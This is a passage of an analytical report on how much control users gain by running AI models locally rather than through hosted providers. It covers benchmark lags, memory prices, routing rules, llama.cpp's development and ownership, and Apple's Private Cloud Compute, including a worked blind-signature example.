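On GPQA-Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

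Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The Arena result fits that warning because Arena is the only one of the four benchmarks without an answer key, although its votes have their own problems. Small models were also catching up on Arena, gaining 125 points a year against 80 for frontier models.

The allowance of 8,000 tokens is low for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI notes that some average 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the key-value cache from about 6.6 gigabytes to 15. By the same arithmetic, the card has room for only about 25 billion parameters.

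### Models that anyone may download and few can run

Epoch AI's more recent figure measures a different gap, between closed models and the best open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the open models had lagged by four months on average since January, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The figure for October 2025 was around three months.

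Most of these models don't fit on a home machine. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Four laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory each could not hold it. A business can stop depending on the developer by renting servers to run such a model, but its prompts then go to a machine that someone else owns.

The size of the gap also depends on the date and the skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer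 lags of six to seven months for finding and exploiting security flaws and about seven months for the visual reasoning needed to assemble IKEA furniture.

For home machines, the total lag might be longer than the 2025 study found. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of mid-2026, in roughly 18 months. Open models trail closed ones by four months, so the total lag would be nearly two years. This is one speaker's forecast, and it concerns demanding agent work, where small models may be further behind than on exam questions.

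### A million questions for local models

Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked what share of people's questions a local model can handle. They collected 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and about 38,500 exam questions, and gave them to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. The exam and reasoning questions had reference answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, another language model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and a win or tie counted as success.

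The best local model of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded on 23.2% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.7% in 2024 and GPT-OSS 120B reached 71.3% in 2025, but running GPT-OSS 120B takes a computer like the 128-gigabyte M4 Max. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 4 billion parameters, succeeded on about 60% and 49%. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 38% of a subset of the questions and took 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 seconds on the M4 Max.

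A local model that ties with Qwen3-235B doesn't necessarily match the best hosted models. Qwen3-235B scores 146 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out within weeks of it, and hosted models have improved since. The 71.3% is best understood as the share of a fixed set of 2025 questions that a local model can answer acceptably. For many purposes, that share is more useful than a comparison with the best models, because tasks such as rewriting a complaint letter don't require one.

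The study also gives a higher figure, 88.7%, for sending each question to whichever local model does best on it. This is a ceiling that no real product could reach, since choosing perfectly means knowing the right answer in advance. Part of it may also be luck. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed at random, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or 88%.

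Real models do much better than guessing, and they often make the same mistakes, so the calculation doesn't show how much of the 88.7% is luck. But it helps explain why, on three of the four sets of questions, the best of 20-odd local models beat the best of three leading hosted models, including GPT-5. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of local models to choose from.

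How well local models perform depends heavily on the kind of question. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model gave a good answer to about 99% of the chat prompts but only about 41% of the reasoning questions. The tests excluded prompts longer than 32,000 characters, and each consisted of a single question and a single answer.

### One laptop from 2024 to 2026

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares local models over time while holding laptop memory constant at 128 gigabytes. For each date, it uses the most expensive MacBook Pro then on sale and selects the open-weight model with the highest Artificial Analysis score among those that fit in memory and generate at least 5 tokens per second.

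| Date | Best model on the laptop | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 entry breaks the article's rule, because the Qwen model that scored 16 was still available. The score jumped to 33 when mixture-of-experts models arrived.

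DeepSeek V4 Flash's score of 47 is probably a little high for a model running locally, because it comes from the full-precision version on a server. The model has 284 billion parameters and fits only because a volunteer compressed most of them to about 2 bits each. Even ordinary 4-bit quantization usually lowers the score by 1 to 3 points. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it may be just as good in practice, and it also fits on a gaming graphics card.

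The article calculates that local intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The series shows how much more the laptop can do, but not whether it is catching up with hosted models, which also improved over the same two years.

### Tasks that take hours

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again. Agents and reasoning models both use far more tokens than a chat. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked a newer laptop-sized model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At its default setting, the model took 21 minutes to generate 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing. Lower settings are faster, but an agent that needs dozens of steps this long could run all day.

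Reliability is a bigger problem than speed. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes using Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters at a small software company. The workstation graphics card paid for itself within two or three months on one use. But the models sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, more so when Ellis compressed them to fit a consumer card, and Ellis still doesn't trust them to work unsupervised. This is one company's experience, but an agent that someone has to watch is much less useful.

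Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of 245 agent tasks. One open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on a desktop computer with an M4 Max chip and 39.7% on a server with eight Nvidia chips. It completed nearly as many tasks on the desktop but took about eleven times as long. Because this compares the same open model on two machines, it doesn't measure the gap between that model and the best hosted agents.

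The testing organization METR measures that gap with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models* gives METR's figure for Kimi K2 in November 2025 as 58 minutes, level with the older closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kimi K2 is far too large to run on a laptop, and its horizon was 15 minutes when the required success rate was 80%.

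Large projects may also need many agents at once. A hundred agents generating 50 tokens per second each for eight hours produce 144 million tokens. A laptop running one agent at 30 tokens per second would take about 56 days to generate as many. Batching would help, but at Mistral 7B's cache size per token, the caches for a hundred conversations of 32,768 tokens take up 430 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the best laptop.

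### Whether control follows capability

These limits support the sceptical argument that control over AI goes to whoever runs the most capable systems. A few companies hold both the strongest models and the computing power to run many agents for hours. If the most valuable work needs both, those companies set the terms for it, and local models give users control over only the easier work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When computing power is scarce, its owners can decide which customers to serve as well as what to charge.

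The reply is that people mostly use AI for easier work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which 77% of ChatGPT queries concerned practical guidance, information or writing. A local model can also be useful without being the best. The LessWrong commenter has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes codes with the smaller Qwen3.6 27B, because having to supervise it closely keeps the commenter familiar with the code.

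A usable fallback can matter even if people rarely use it. Suppose a provider starts keeping prompts for advertising. A customer with a good laptop can switch to a local model and accept slower and somewhat worse answers, so the provider can keep that customer only if its terms bother them less than those answers would. Providers usually offer everyone the same terms, so customers who could leave also protect those who couldn't. But this protection covers only tasks that the local model can do. A software company that relies on hosted agents for long projects can't credibly threaten to move them to a laptop. It might move them to a large open-weight model on rented servers, since Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. That would weaken the model developers,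 but the company would still depend on the owners of the servers.

Much of the disagreement is over what to count. For example, local models could answer 80% of requests while the other 20% accounted for most of the money and influence. Current evidence seems to support the reply on advice, writing and short coding questions, and the sceptical argument on long agent work.

Better evidence would come from watching what customers do when a provider raises prices or tightens its rules. Local models would be a real fallback if many customers switched to them and stayed, but a mostly theoretical one if customers complained and kept paying. Figures on how providers' revenue divides between short questions and long agent tasks would also help, as would regular time-horizon tests of models that fit in 16 or 32 gigabytes. Those tests would need to track demand too, because the sceptics' point would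 still hold if local models learned to do hour-long tasks just as employers came to expect week-long ones.

### Memory prices and who can afford a fallback

A local fallback only helps people whose devices can run it, and devices that can are becoming more expensive. The market research firm IDC expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, a total increase of about 50% in two years (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC also expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027. The main cause is AI data centres, whose orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the world's capacity for making working memory and flash storage. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

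Sales of cheap phones will fall the most. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC forecasts sales of 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Their share of the market would fall from 42% to 19%. This explains part of the rise in the average phone price, because selling fewer cheap phones raises the average even if no other phone costs more.

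In May 2026, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would fall that year by 23% in the Middle East and Africa and by 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, but by only 6.3% in North America, where most phones sold cost over $800. Worldwide shipments in the third quarter were 22% lower than a year earlier (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

New devices may also have less memory for the same money. In iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, IDC gives the example of a phone that had 12 gigabytes of working memory a year earlier and might now have 8. The iPhone that reached 38% in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' test also has 8 gigabytes, but it is an expensive phone with a fast chip.

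Laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory were still on sale for under $500 in December 2026, though IDC warned that this might be the last chance to buy one at that price. Such a laptop can run an 8-billion-parameter model, the size that succeeded on about 57% of the questions, but it doesn't have enough memory to run the 15-gigabyte Qwen model alongside the operating system.

Hosted and local AI therefore compete for memory from the same factories, and growth in either makes the other more expensive. A $150 phone can still open a hosted chatbot in its browser. People who can afford only that phone, or who keep an old one for longer, will depend most on providers and have the fewest alternatives.

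### Who writes the routing rule

Hybrid routing divides requests between a local model and a hosted one. Before either model answers, a router, which may be a small model or a list of rules, estimates whether the local model can handle the request and sends only the hard ones to the hosted model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used this method to get the energy and cost savings in their simulation of a day's requests.

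Their simulation also shows how a routing rule affects privacy. A perfect router would have kept 80.7% of requests on local machines. The more realistic router was right 80% of the time and sent every request it misjudged to the hosted model, to protect the quality of the answers. As a result, about 65% of requests stayed local and 35% went out, although only 19% needed to. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that improving a router beyond 80% matters less than adding more local models. That may be true for energy, but each mistake can also send private text to a company that didn't need to see it.

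A rule that routes prompts by difficulty can also single out sensitive subjects. In the chat tests, GPT-OSS 120B failed to match the larger model on 6.6% of computing and mathematics prompts, 11.1% of medical practice prompts and 12.9% of legal services prompts. If a router sent a server only the prompts on which GPT-OSS 120B fell short, it would send legal prompts at about twice the rate of computing and mathematics prompts.

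A person who writes the rule for routing requests can put privacy first, for example by having the laptop process everything in a health folder and accepting weaker answers. An app developer might send more requests to a data centre to avoid complaints about quality, or fewer to save on server bills. The maker of an operating system can set the rule for its own features on every device it sells, as Apple does. The rule decides which model answers and which company sees the prompt. Whoever can update it remotely can therefore change both without changing either model, and the user might notice only that some answers arrive a little faster.

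## Downloaded models on personal computers: llama.cpp and Hugging Face

People can avoid routing rules written by others by downloading a model file and running it with a program they choose. Many of the popular programs, including Ollama and LM Studio, rely on llama.cpp, a free runtime that one developer started in an evening. Its users don't need a provider, but they do depend on the people who maintain the runtime, the companies that make chips, the companies that release weights, and Hugging Face, the website where most users find the files.

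### An evening in March 2023

Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, was sceptical of AI at first. In 2022 he was writing, as a hobby, a small library for machine-learning arithmetic called ggml. In an interview with The Changelog, a software podcast, he recalled using it to run GPT-2, an early language model, and posting the result online, where it attracted almost no interest. A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and Gerganov realized he had written about 90% of the code needed to run it.

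His version, whisper.cpp, ran on ordinary processors. OpenAI's code had taken 20 hours to transcribe an episode on a Mac for Jerod Santo, one of the podcast's hosts, and whisper.cpp did the same job in four or five minutes. The weights were identical, so the difference came from the software. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, since Santo may have set up the original badly and OpenAI's code used a slower method by default.

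Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. People had to apply for the weights and accept Meta's terms, and Meta's code required Nvidia hardware. Gerganov estimated that the largest version would need about 40 gigabytes of memory, including 32.5 for the weights at 4 bits each. A well-equipped MacBook could hold that much. He wrote llama.cpp after work on a Friday and published it that night. In the original notes for llama.cpp (2023), he gave the goal as running the model at 4 bits on a MacBook and added, "I have no idea if it works correctly." He had tested only the 7-billion-parameter version.

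The project's founding statement is titled "Inference at the edge", according to Brevis Research's *llama cpp*. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) quote its aim to "bring ideas from the cloud to the device, in the hands of users", and see the project as an explicit alternative to dependence on the cloud. Gerganov was more modest on the podcast, saying he was mostly doing it for fun and found Whisper more useful, though he remarked that big corporations produced and held most of the interesting models.

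In June 2023 he founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the work, with early funding from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The program reached version 1.0.0 in November 2026. *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) describes it as running on everything from home computers to company servers.

### From a model's page to an answer

The person with the hospital letter could summarize it on a laptop without sending it anywhere. They would need a model, a file in the right format, a runtime and a driver for the laptop's chip, and different parties control these.

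Most people look for models on Hugging Face, a hub where developers upload weights and visitors search, compare download counts and read descriptions. A developer can withdraw a model or make people accept terms before downloading it. Hugging Face can remove a model or make it harder to find. Neither can control a copy that is already on someone's laptop, and people can also share copies through other websites, file-sharing networks or USB sticks.

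Developers usually publish weights in a form meant for Hugging Face's Transformers library, so the next step is conversion. A script that comes with llama.cpp turns the weights into a GGUF file, which also holds the information a runtime needs to interpret them. A second tool quantizes the result. Anyone can do this themselves, but many people download a GGUF file that a stranger or a company has already prepared. Whoever prepared it chose how many bits to keep, and may have made a mistake or tampered with the model. As Rickard points out in *Lessons from llama.cpp*, quantization is also permanent, so someone who has only the 4-bit file can't recover the original weights.

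The runtime then loads the file, but only if the runtime has code for that model's design. When a developer releases a model with a new design, llama.cpp can't run it until somebody writes that code, and the maintainers decide whether and when to add it to the official version. Many users never see llama.cpp because they use it through another app. LM Studio puts a desktop app around it, and Ollama adds a curated catalogue from which people download models by name, so the makers of these apps also influence what people run.

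Finally, the chip maker's driver passes the calculations to the graphics processor. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is proprietary, and Nvidia decides which chips it supports and for how long. A user whose graphics chip loses support can run the model on the main processor instead, usually more slowly.

In a March 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026), Gerganov calls this chain fragile, saying that different parties develop its components and that what a user observes is very probably still broken in some subtle way. One common fault is a wrong chat template, the pattern that marks where each speaker's turn begins. It can make a good model give poor answers, and the user may blame the weights. One company can test the whole chain for a hosted model and answer complaints about it, but someone running a model on a laptop has to find the fault alone or ask volunteers.

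### The case for user control

The llama.cpp project promises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits" on its website, *llama.app*. An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer, and telemetry is data that a program reports back to its maker. Outsiders can check this promise because the code is public.

A person with a model file and a runtime can keep using them without an account, anyone's permission or an internet connection. The provider of a hosted model can suspend a customer's account over a suspected breach of its rules, a failed payment or the country they live in, and it can change those rules at any time.

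No one charges for each use of a local model either. Willison (2026) ran a Qwen model through llama.cpp in April and had it draw a cat-like creature on a glowing motorcycle, which took 6,575 tokens and 4 minutes 25 seconds. If the computer drew 100 watts, that is about 0.007 kilowatt-hours, or a fifth of a cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The computer costs far more, but once someone owns it, another attempt costs almost nothing. This makes it practical to try an idea fifty times or to have a model read every line of a sensor's output all day. Tao of Mac (2026), a technology blog, describes two years of fitting language models onto small single-board computers, partly for jobs of this kind.

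Running the model locally also protects privacy better, because a company that never receives the hospital letter can't leak it, sell it or hand it over. Cloudflare may well keep its promises about prompts, but a new owner could change the policy, a court could order the company to keep records, or a thief could break in. The letter's text may still leave traces on the laptop, but the owner can at least look for them and delete them.

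A downloaded file also keeps working after its maker withdraws it. Providers retire hosted models and replace them with versions that behave differently, sometimes for the better. With the same weights, runtime version and settings, a sociologist who used a downloaded model to sort 10,000 interview answers can repeat the procedure five years later, and a small firm that spent months adjusting its prompts to one model can keep using them.

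Users can also modify the model. They can train it further on their own documents, compress it to run on an older machine, or train it to stop refusing requests. They can change the runtime as well. The licence on the weights may restrict some of this, as Meta's first LLaMA terms did, but it doesn't stop the software from working.

Together, these points make a strong case because none of them relies on a company's continued goodwill. The developer Simon Willison made part of this case the day after llama.cpp came out, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. He described thousands of hackers starting to find out what life is like with a GPT-3-class model on their own hardware. Adam Stacoviak, Santo's co-host on The Changelog, described the appeal as play, with people free to experiment by their own rules, in their own time and without rate limits.

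The weakest point of running models locally is unequal access. Tao of Mac describes a serious rift developing between people who bought suitable hardware in time, or can spend thousands of euros on it now, and everyone else. Rising memory prices will probably widen that rift.

### Who does the work

Lee and colleagues accept much of this case but argue that it overlooks the infrastructure. They collected all 7,681 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that llama.cpp's maintainers merged into the official version between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes mainly by the files they altered, and used membership lists, email addresses and public profiles to work out who employed the contributors. They then read company announcements, blogs and project discussions for evidence of motives.

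Over those three years, llama.cpp grew from supporting one family of models on ordinary processors to supporting 104 model families and 17 hardware backends, each the code for one type of chip or programming system. Individual contributors made about 65% of the merged changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, as the share from companies and the core team grew. The number of changes individuals make may not have fallen, since these are percentages of each quarter's total.

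The companies mostly work on hardware backends. A typical backend received 40 merged changes, compared with 5 for a typical model family. The table shows the backend work alongside each chip maker's share of downloads from the project's release page.

| Chip maker | Merged changes to its backend | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | About 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel | About 280 | 4.5% |
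| Huawei | About 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | Fewer | 5.5% |
| Qualcomm | Fewer | 0.5% |

Nvidia's lead is much smaller here than in data centres, where it takes 80 to 90% of AI chip revenue, according to one estimate that Lee and colleagues cite. The other five companies have little or no share of the data-centre business, but they can still compete in local AI.

Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the CUDA backend. Its most active contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on it as an individual. AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics chips, reuse the backend's code by adding thin layers that swap CUDA's commands for their own.

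Nvidia has put more effort into Vulkan, an open standard for programming graphics chips of any brand. Its share of the work on llama.cpp's Vulkan backend rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by 2026. One of its changes added support for a feature found only in Nvidia's hardware and drivers, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all brands could follow. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that Nvidia is steering Vulkan toward its own chips. That seems right on speed, but an optional feature makes Nvidia's chips faster without slowing anyone else's, so the evidence shows a growing advantage for Nvidia rather than the exclusion of other brands.

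Companies that make models do little of the work of supporting them. In the 69 model families with at least five merged changes, the median number from the model's own maker was zero, and makers did 6.7% of the work overall. The core team did 34.4%, and people whose employer the researchers couldn't identify did 30.2%. Lee and colleagues regard this as a burden that model makers leave to others. It is also good for user control, because a model can run on home computers without its maker's help. But a small group of people then decides which models to support first.

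### Hugging Face, then Nvidia

In February 2026 ggml.ai joined Hugging Face, and Gerganov and the core team became Hugging Face employees. The code kept its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Hugging Face's engineers had already written the conversion script and the feature that downloads models from the hub. The company earns most of its money from managed versions of its platform and from business customers, so it gains nothing by closing off open models. Lee and colleagues describe its interest as remaining the place where people go to find, convert and run them.

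Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, welcomed the move. He argued that Hugging Face had been a good steward of Transformers and that closer links between the two projects could mean that new models work with llama.cpp from the day they come out. That would relieve the volunteers who now add support by hand, but it would also make llama.cpp more dependent on Hugging Face's conventions.

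Lee and colleagues conclude that running models locally lets more people take part but moves control to hardware makers, the hub and the core maintainers. They describe Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point", a sociological term for a place everyone has to go through to get what they want. They attribute its strength to neutrality. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, and it reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate.

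That neutrality ended later in 2026, when Gerganov announced that Nvidia had acquired Hugging Face. He welcomed the deal, noting that Nvidia's engineers had contributed code and supplied test hardware for more than a year, and promised that llama.cpp would remain hardware-agnostic and that work on every backend would continue. Lee and colleagues had described hardware makers, the hub and the maintainers as separate holders of power, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now owns the hub and employs the maintainers. If control does move to whoever runs this infrastructure, Nvidia has more of it than any company had when Lee and colleagues collected their data.

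### Whether influence over defaults is control

Nvidia still can't take back what people already have. The MIT licence on the published code lets others continue it under a new name, and a GGUF file on a laptop doesn't expire. If Hugging Face closed, the laptop could still summarise the hospital letter. The terms for future code are less certain, because Gerganov's company has long reserved the option, on its one-page website *GGML*, of developing extensions under a commercial licence.

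Forking the code, or continuing it independently, is legally easy but takes work. The 7,681 merged changes amount to about 210 a month, or seven a day, and a fork's maintainers would have to keep up that pace to match the original. Keeping one model running on one kind of chip is much more realistic. The typical model family needed only five changes, so a few capable people could probably do this for years, and coding agents reduce the work.

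Forks of llama.cpp already exist, but snajpa (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, complained in *Portable LLMs with llamafile* that most of them never try to get their changes into the original, which was itself changing rapidly. A fork that develops separately in these conditions gradually loses access to other people's improvements. Individuals therefore have a real right to fork the project, but they can use it only on a small scale.

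Companies could maintain a fork on a large scale. The five other chip makers in the table together account for 25.5% of downloads, slightly more than Nvidia. If Nvidia let the backends for their chips decay, Apple, AMD or Intel would have a motive to support a fork and the engineers to do it. This probably protects users against open sabotage better than Gerganov's promise does, but it is weaker against slow neglect. If support for new models reached AMD's chips three weeks after Nvidia's each time, no single delay would justify a fork, but buyers would notice which brand got support first.

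Defaults also gradually influence which models people use. A short option in llama.cpp downloads a model from Hugging Face and stores it in the folder that Hugging Face's other tools use. The project's website suggests four groups of models to newcomers, two from Google and one each from Alibaba and OpenAI. Anyone can load a different file from their own disk, but newcomers have little basis for choosing differently, and popular models attract more testing and more work.

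The GGUF format is another possible source of dependence. Rickard called its predecessor a form of "library lock-in" because only llama.cpp could read the files, but noted that anyone could write another program to read them. Hugging Face did so in September 2026, as Sun (2026) announced in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*. Having a second runtime for the same files makes users less dependent on llama.cpp, but it does less to reduce their dependence on Hugging Face, whose staff maintain both runtimes.

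The power a default gives depends on how hard it is to refuse. Someone who already has a working model can refuse without losing anything, and neither Nvidia nor the maintainers can interfere. A newcomer would have to learn how the files and formats work, and the owner of an unusual chip may have no alternative unless somebody writes the code. All of them are still in a stronger position than the customer of a hosted service, whose provider can end access the same day. Lee and colleagues are therefore right that a few organizations shape what people will run next, but "control" is too strong a word for their influence over models already in use.

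Their data shows who contributes, which is only indirect evidence of power. More direct evidence would be a record of refusals and delays, such as useful changes that the maintainers turned down or models that Hugging Face removed. Researchers could also test the effect of the Nvidia acquisition by measuring how long it takes before each new model runs well on Nvidia's chips and on its rivals' chips, and whether the gap grows after the deal.

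### Where the next weights come from

Users' more serious dependence is on companies continuing to release model weights. In principle, users can copy the llama.cpp runtime and write their own drivers, but they can't train a competitive model at home. Gerganov's 2023 remark about who produces the interesting models still holds.

Many of these companies are Chinese. Lee and colleagues counted 36 model architectures (designs that need their own code) from Chinese companies in llama.cpp, compared with 18 from large American technology companies and 20 from academic institutions. Nine more Chinese models arrived in the last quarter of 2025 and seven in the first quarter of 2026. These are counts of designs rather than users, but the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek are also prominent among the best models for a laptop in the previous section.

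A company can stop releasing weights whenever it decides that selling access pays better, and a government can press it to stop. If every company stopped, today's files would keep working but fall further behind hosted models. A model for summarizing letters might remain good enough for a decade, but one for writing software would need newer knowledge much sooner because programming tools change. Having several sources offers some protection, since Google and OpenAI have also released open weights and are unlikely to stop at the same time as their Chinese competitors.

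This dependence complicates a remedy that Lee and colleagues propose. They want American regulators to require companies that release models above a certain size to supply conversion scripts and tested code for at least one system other than CUDA. That would move the work from volunteers to the companies that caused it. But releasing weights is voluntary, and a company that finds the rule burdensome can comply by releasing nothing. Lee and colleagues also propose public funding for runtimes and conversion tools, which avoids this problem. Such funding might also have given ggml.ai an alternative to joining a larger company, since its early investment paid for work for a while but not for permanent maintenance.

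### The six powers on one laptop

The owner of a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can download Qwen3.6 27B as a GGUF file and run it with llama.cpp. She can choose any model that a company has released, that llama.cpp supports and that fits in memory, and she can switch to another as soon as it has downloaded. On an employer's laptop, the IT department might make that choice for her.

She also decides when the model changes, because its weights stay the same until she replaces or retrains them. Updating the runtime can affect how well the model runs, but it doesn't change the weights file. An app built on llama.cpp may update itself, which gives its maker some influence, though she could avoid this by using llama.cpp directly.

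No provider sees her prompts, but as on a phone, her privacy still depends on the app, the operating system, and any other software with access to her files or screen. If she connects the model to a web search tool, her search terms leave the laptop.

She controls only part of the filtering. No separate guardrail checks her prompts unless she installs one, but Alibaba's training determined which requests the model refuses and how it treats disputed subjects, and that behavior is built into the weights. She can try to change it with further training, which takes skill and may make the model worse at other things, or she can pick a model from a different company.

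Neither Alibaba nor Hugging Face can stop her from using the file. A law could forbid her to have it, but enforcing that would require finding it on her laptop. She is more likely to lose the file because her laptop breaks, and a backup copy removes most of that risk.

She has least say over the conditions under which hardware and software will run the model. The chip maker decides what its driver supports, and the operating system's maker decides which programs the system will open. On a laptop these companies currently allow almost anything, so she may never notice their control unless she buys a new computer and its graphics driver no longer works with the runtime she uses.

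## Apple's on-device models and Private Cloud Compute

An iPhone owner using Apple's AI features has much less control than someone running llama.cpp on a laptop, but can still have a good deal of privacy. Apple makes the hardware and the operating system, supplies the models behind Apple Intelligence (its name for the AI features in its products) and decides which requests stay on the device. But it has gone to unusual lengths to stop itself from reading what people send to its servers.

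### Five models, two of them on the device

In June 2026 Apple announced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models, a family of five that it built with Google.

| Model | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The device | Everyday text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's more capable devices | Dictation, expressive voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most requests that leave the device |
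| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Making and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Agent tasks, complex reasoning |

AFM 3 Core Advanced, the model that keeps most of its weights in flash storage, needs at least 12 gigabytes of working memory. This requirement excludes the standard iPhone 17, as noted in a comment collected in *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27*.

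Apple says the models draw on the technologies behind Google's Gemini. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said in June that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*. Helping to build a model doesn't let a company see what people type into it.

Apple's graders compared each new model with its predecessor. They preferred the new on-device model, AFM 3 Core, on 45.6% of text prompts and the old one on 23.3%. For the server model, AFM 3 Cloud, the split was 64.7% to 8.7%. The server model seems to have improved more, so people may now lose more quality when a request stays on the phone.

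### Where a request goes

Suppose the person with the hospital letter opens it in Apple's Notes app and taps "Summarize". In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart Apple's software to see how it handles such requests. They studied macOS 15 and iOS 26, the versions before the current ones. A background program chooses between the local model and Apple's servers, mainly by the type of request. Proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, while summaries, lists, tables and custom instructions went to a server, so the letter would have left the phone.

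The device didn't tell the user about this choice, and no setting restricted Apple Intelligence to local models. Dittmar and colleagues also write that all of a user's emails go to the servers once Apple Intelligence is on. That claim looks too strong, because in their own results the automatic inbox previews run locally and only the separate "Summarize" function runs remotely.

Apple can move a feature between the device and its servers in an update. In the tests on macOS 15.4, Image Playground generated pictures on the device. By September 2026, Apple's privacy notice used the app as its example of a feature that sends the user's description to a server. The new pictures are probably much better, but the user didn't choose to give up local processing for them.

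Users can at least check afterwards which requests left the device, using a report in the privacy settings that they can export as a file. They have to turn the report on first, and it doesn't let them approve requests before they are sent.

### From the phone to the server and back

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too hard for the device. On an ordinary server, the company running the model could read these requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes building a server that its own operator can't look into and having the phone check this before it sends anything.

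The phone first needs permission to use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It proves to an identity server that it is an eligible Apple device, receives a long-lived token, and uses that to collect batches of single-use tokens. Apple signs them with a method called a blind signature. In the RSA version, Apple publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. A valid signature on token *m* is *m*ᵈ, where all results are remainders after division by *N*. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends Apple *m* × *r*ᵉ. Apple signs that and returns

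(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*.

The phone divides by *r* and has a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. With toy values of *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends Apple 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. Apple computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28, which the phone halves to get 14. Anyone can check this signature, since 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the original token. Apple saw 7 and 28 when it signed, and it sees 5 and 14 when the phone spends the token, but it can't connect the two pairs without knowing *r*. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

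The request then travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay gets the phone's network address but can't read the request, and Apple's servers never receive the address.

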